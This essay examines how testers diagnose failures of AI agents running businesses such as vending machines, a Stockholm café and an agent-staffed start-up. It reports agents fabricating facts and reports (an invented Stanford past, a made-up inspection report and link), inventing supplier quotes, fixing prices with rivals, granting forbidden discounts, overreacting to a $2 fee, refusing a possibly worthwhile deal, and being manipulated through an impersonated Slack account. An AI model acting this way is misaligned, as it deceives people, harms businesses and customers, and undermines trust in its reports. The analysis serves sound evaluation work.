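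The tester has to replay the night many times with the change and many times without it, because a single rerun can mislead. If the agent makes this mistake 60% of the time, a useless change will seem to fix it in 40% of single reruns. Suppose the agent orders sandwiches for Monday in 15 of 25 unchanged replays, but in only 1 of 25 when the barista's message appears just above the order form. Then the agent probably failed because the message was out of view. A drop from 15 to 10 would be inconclusive, since the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

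Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that work together. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a sensible rule and broke it in the next turn. Better notes alone wouldn't have helped that agent because it didn't follow the ones it had, and a model better at following rules would still have needed a written rule to follow. If no single change fixes a failure, the tester has to try making two changes at once.

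### One incident, many possible causes

The vending-machine agent that reported a $2 fee to the FBI may have done so because its tools gave it a misleading error, because it had lost track of its earlier messages, or because its training data contained many complaints about fraud. The story fits all three explanations, so it can't show which is right.

A system's instructions are another possible cause of failure. The journalist Evan Ratliff, who founded a company staffed by agents, points out in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) that small changes to a model's instructions can change its behaviour a lot. He says Anthropic hasn't published the full instructions for its vending machine, so outsiders can't tell how much of the odd behaviour the instructions encouraged.

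A real incident also happens only once. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs calls this the "N = 1 problem". His company addresses it by copying a real business, including everything the agent has experienced there, and continuing the copy as a simulation. One of its radio agents, running on Gemini, had agreed to a listener's request to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the replays and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

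The models all faced the same request with the same history, so the choice of model clearly mattered. In some replays, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's past and the need for care before it played the song anyway, so ignorance didn't cause those failures. But 25 replays without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, and they cover only one request.

In other cases the scaffold is at fault. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a Slack integration that showed the agents only each user's name. Some people created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The order never went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase. The agent had almost no way to tell the two accounts apart, though someone reading the chat would probably blame the model for being gullible. A more suspicious model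 might have refused this order, but the security hole would have remained.

### What happens when testers classify failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several agents share a job, for example with one writing a program and another testing it. They sorted the failures in 1,642 logs from seven such systems into 14 types. Repeating a step was the most common type, at about 16% of failures, and losing the conversation history accounted for about 3%.

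These counts are useful for deciding where to look first, but the categories describe symptoms. An agent may repeat a step because it no longer has a record of the first attempt or because its instructions didn't include a stopping condition.

Cemri and colleagues came closer to identifying the causes of failure by changing one system while keeping the same model. Clearer rules about each agent's role raised the system's success rate by 9.4 percentage points. In another experiment, checking the finished work against the original goal raised it by 15.6 points. So some of the failures came from how people had organised the agents. But these experiments used models from the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones may respond differently. For instance, Claude Fable 5 made less money in CEO-Bench when the testers moved it from a simple scaffold to Claude Code.

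### Missing records and false ones

An agent that works for months depends on what its scaffold saves and later shows it. Ratliff's company, HurumoAI, shows two ways this can go wrong. He began building it in June 2025, staffed it with agents, including a co-founder and a head of human resources, and later added a human intern called Julia.

The first problem was that the agents forgot what they had done. According to Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, they gave Julia work and then couldn't remember assigning it. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that one agent dismissed her by voicemail and later wrote to her as if she still worked there.

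The second problem was false memories. Ratliff had given Kyle, the agent serving as chief executive, little background beyond being a start-up founder. When he asked Kyle about itself on the phone, it claimed to have studied at Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups. The scaffold saved the conversation in Kyle's memory, a document Kyle consulted before later conversations. Kyle then repeated the story, and the scaffold saved each repetition there too.

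Ratliff thinks the document reached about 300 pages, and he estimates that about 10% of what his agents told him was made up. If the same share of Kyle's memory is false, that is about 30 pages. Outsiders could also add false memories. If someone wrote to Kyle about a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would send a friendly reply with details of the meals, and the trip would enter its memory. A dishonest supplier could try the same trick on a café's agent by "reminding" it of a price it had never agreed to.

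The model invented the facts, and the scaffold kept them in memory without labelling their source. A tester could tell the two faults apart by deleting the Stanford entries and calling Kyle again. If Kyle then invented another university, cleaning up the memory wouldn't be enough. Labelling each entry with its source might help either way, because the agent could then give a bank statement more weight than its own earlier claims.

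Some of the inventions are more damning than others. An agent playing a founder needs some kind of past, so the instructions may partly explain the invented degree. But another agent, Ash, reported a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones when no development had taken place, and nothing in its role as chief technology officer called for that.

Lost records are a good explanation for a mistake only if the agent stops making it when shown the relevant record. Simply showing an agent more of its past can do harm, as it did in YC-Bench. Kyle's memory document recorded that Kyle was an AI, but Kyle occasionally denied this, perhaps because the scaffold had shown it a different part of the document.

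### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks even excellent notes wouldn't be enough. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and keep making small improvements. A language model stores what it learned in training as numbers, which normally stay fixed while it works. After six months in a café, an agent has therefore gained only its records, and a fresh copy with the same records would do the job just as well.

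Patel compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student. However good the instructions become, no student will play well on the first attempt. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as picking clips to post. They improved during a session as he corrected them, but lost the improvement by the next session. Having the model summarise each session didn't solve this. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

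The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that training on feedback could work much as learning does for people, who notice that something went well or badly and adjust. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thinks that difficulty learning from feedback isn't the main obstacle in most tasks. In mid-2025, agents did worse than people on three-hour programming tasks, which are too short for much learning on the job, and he blamed confusion and poor use of tools.

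Another reader pointed out in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that models do learn within a session, so an agent's whole career could be one long session. The reader acknowledged that a software engineer's career might contain a million times more text than the million tokens a model could read at the time. The reader also noted that each new token takes more computation to produce as the session gets longer, and that the benefit of additional examples fades quickly.

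The heads of AI companies disagree too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel about the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that it may not be a real barrier, according to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises podcasts. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, blames Patel's limited practice with the tools.

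In principle, it is easy to use cafés to test Patel's view that the lack of lasting learning holds agents back. A new human manager and an agent would run similar cafés for six months, without any change to the agent's model, and researchers would compare how much each improves on daily orders. If the agent improves as much as the person by using its notes, the lack of lasting learning isn't what holds it back. If the agent does worse than the person in the first week, before either has had time to learn, something else must explain at least that part of the gap.

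### Pleasing customers and making things up

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreeable answers. An agent built on such a model may try to please a customer who wants a discount. Andon Labs found that its vending agents gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it. Reminding the agents of the profit goal helped, which suggests that they understood the goal but gave more weight to the customers' wishes.

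The agent that offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 is an extreme case. A customer had asked it to put scores for "trust" and "business" in every message, and it seemed to prioritize raising those scores over making a profit. But an agent can also set a low price because it lacks information about its costs. If it undercharges just as often when no customer has asked for anything, trying to please customers isn't the main cause.

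The same eagerness may explain some false claims. Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for the latest safety inspection report, which didn't exist. The agent noted in its recorded reasoning that it didn't have the file, but it sent him a made-up link and a summary describing the wiring as being in good order. A better search tool wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent had already established that it had no report to send.

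In other cases an agent makes a false statement because it hasn't checked the facts. Andon Labs reports that agents gave customers wrong information about their orders when the facts had dropped out of working memory or the agent hadn't looked them up. If this is the cause, making the agent open the order record before each reply should remove most of the errors, and if it doesn't, the explanation is wrong.

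Even a careful check of the records can miss an error. Petersson reports that Andon Labs asked the Stockholm café's agent, by then running on GPT, to justify the opening hours. The agent found no past sales outside those hours and concluded that the hours were ideal, but the café had never opened at any other time. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch's test when it treated the effect of its own token limit as a finding about other models.

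The café could get the missing evidence only by opening earlier. If an extra hour costs 20 euros in wages, ten mornings cost 200 euros. If the café earns 3 euros per cup, the earlier start pays for itself when about seven people buy coffee each morning.

### Waiting for instructions

Ratliff had hoped his agents might set up the company by themselves within a week, or perhaps within minutes. Instead, he told Clearer Thinking, they "just sit there" unless something prompts them. He connected them to calendar alerts, emails and Slack messages, and then had trouble stopping them, because each agent's message prompted the others to reply. When he joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours and used $30 in credits.

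A language model produces text only when software calls it, so the scaffold causes some of this passivity. The agents in Vending-Bench 2 don't have the problem because the program keeps calling them throughout the simulated year. A tester could use a timer to prompt the idle agent each morning, asking what the business needs. If the agent then finds useful work and does it, the scaffold was at fault, but if it keeps reporting that all is well while the shelves are empty, the fault is in the model.

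Ratliff's agents could be quick once they had a clear task. He says Kyle could find investors interested in AI and email each of them in about 15 minutes. The agents were much worse at deciding whether a task was worth doing, and tended to start work on any product idea that somebody emailed them. Rock-Torcivia reports that they built a working prototype within three months under tight supervision. The app lets an agent procrastinate online on the user's behalf. By May 2026 it had some users but had made no money.

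### Training on problems with quick answers

Recent models have improved partly through training on problems that a program can mark, such as maths and coding puzzles. The model tries a problem many times, the program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

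A program can mark thousands of coding answers long before a café finds out whether it signed a good lease. This difference in the speed of feedback could explain why the same model writes excellent software but can't find customers. A simulator can mark leases quickly too, but a model trained in it learns what makes money in the simulator, which may not make money in a real business.

An accidental experiment gives this explanation some support. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in Vending-Bench, and Andon Labs at first suspected a fault in the benchmark. Anthropic had disclosed that it left out a part of the training meant to develop business skills, and Petersson attributes the drop to that decision. If he is right, the earlier model's commercial skill came largely from practice at business rather than just from its general ability. But Anthropic presumably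 changed other things between the two models, so only a comparison of versions with and without that training would establish the cause.

The explanation would be doubtful if models improved just as fast at kinds of business that nobody had trained them on and where results take months.

### Which failures newer models have reduced

Comparing an old model in one test with a new model in another says little about progress, so it is better to look at the same test or business over time:

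| Failure | Earlier result | Later result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the best plan in an unfamiliar market (EconEvals) | Low scores in 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro averaged 99.6% of the best possible in procurement | Much reduced |
| Fixing prices with rivals (Vending-Bench Arena) | Opus 5 took part in all six games | Opus 5.5 refused in all four games | Reduced |
| Inventing quotes to bargain with suppliers (Vending-Bench) | Opus 4.6 did it | Opus 5.5 still did it | Persisted |
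| Inconsistent results on the same task (τ-bench and GAIA) | Common in 2024 models | Small improvement by mid-2026 | Mostly persisted |
| Bad responses to customers' requests (Stockholm café) | Gemini accepted a 99% discount | GPT refused a possibly useful offer | Replaced by another |

The last row isn't a proper test, because the two models ran the café at different times and faced different customers. It does show why a tester should count good deals refused as well as bad discounts given. GPT refused an offer from an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers and wanted something free in return for publicity. A tester who counted only bad discounts would have recorded the refusal as an improvement, but Petersson thinks the deal could have been worthwhile. If one follower in a thousand had come and bought a coffee, the café would have earned 51 euros from a gift that might have cost it 1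 euro, though the followers may have been fake or lived in another city.

Ratliff also tried successive models in his company. In February 2026 he told Clearer Thinking that AI had become dramatically better at programming, but that AI employees hadn't fundamentally changed. This is one person's impression, formed without a fixed test, but it fits the table fairly well, since the largest gains are in the test that scores the agent after every attempt.

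### Will the remaining gaps close?

On the optimistic reading, the remaining failures will disappear, as the early breakdowns did. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes AI companies' bet that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to keep working on open-ended ones despite mistakes and ambiguity. Agents struggled with the office vending machines at first but now seem to run them well, which is encouraging. One of the writers of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, gives even odds that systems will learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because AI will be speeding up the research by then.

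Sceptics reply that progress has depended on feedback that businesses rarely provide. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that companies wouldn't train models on specific skills, such as making slides, if they expected the models to learn them at work. This is fairly weak evidence, since teaching a skill once may take less effort than having every copy learn it separately. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning from trial and error, has a stronger argument. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed hold that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. They have founded a company to build such agents, so they have an interest in the claim.

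The two camps are closer than they sound. In 2025 Patel himself gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. He put learning on the job as well as a person at 2032. In December 2025 he expected companies to release an early version of such learning within a year, with the human level another five to ten years away. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what will happen by late 2028:

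| What to watch | If the gaps are closing | If slow feedback is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in well-known simulators | Rises quickly | Also rises quickly |
| A kind of business no developer has trained on | Agents do nearly as well as in familiar ones | Agents do much worse |
| One agent's first year in a café | It improves about as much as a new manager | It repeats its early mistakes |
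| Leases, launches and other slow decisions | They improve along with daily orders | They lag well behind daily orders |

Another record in Vending-Bench would fit both readings. The second row is more informative but harder to test, because outsiders rarely know exactly what a developer has trained a model on. A tester could avoid this problem by inventing a new kind of business after the model's release.
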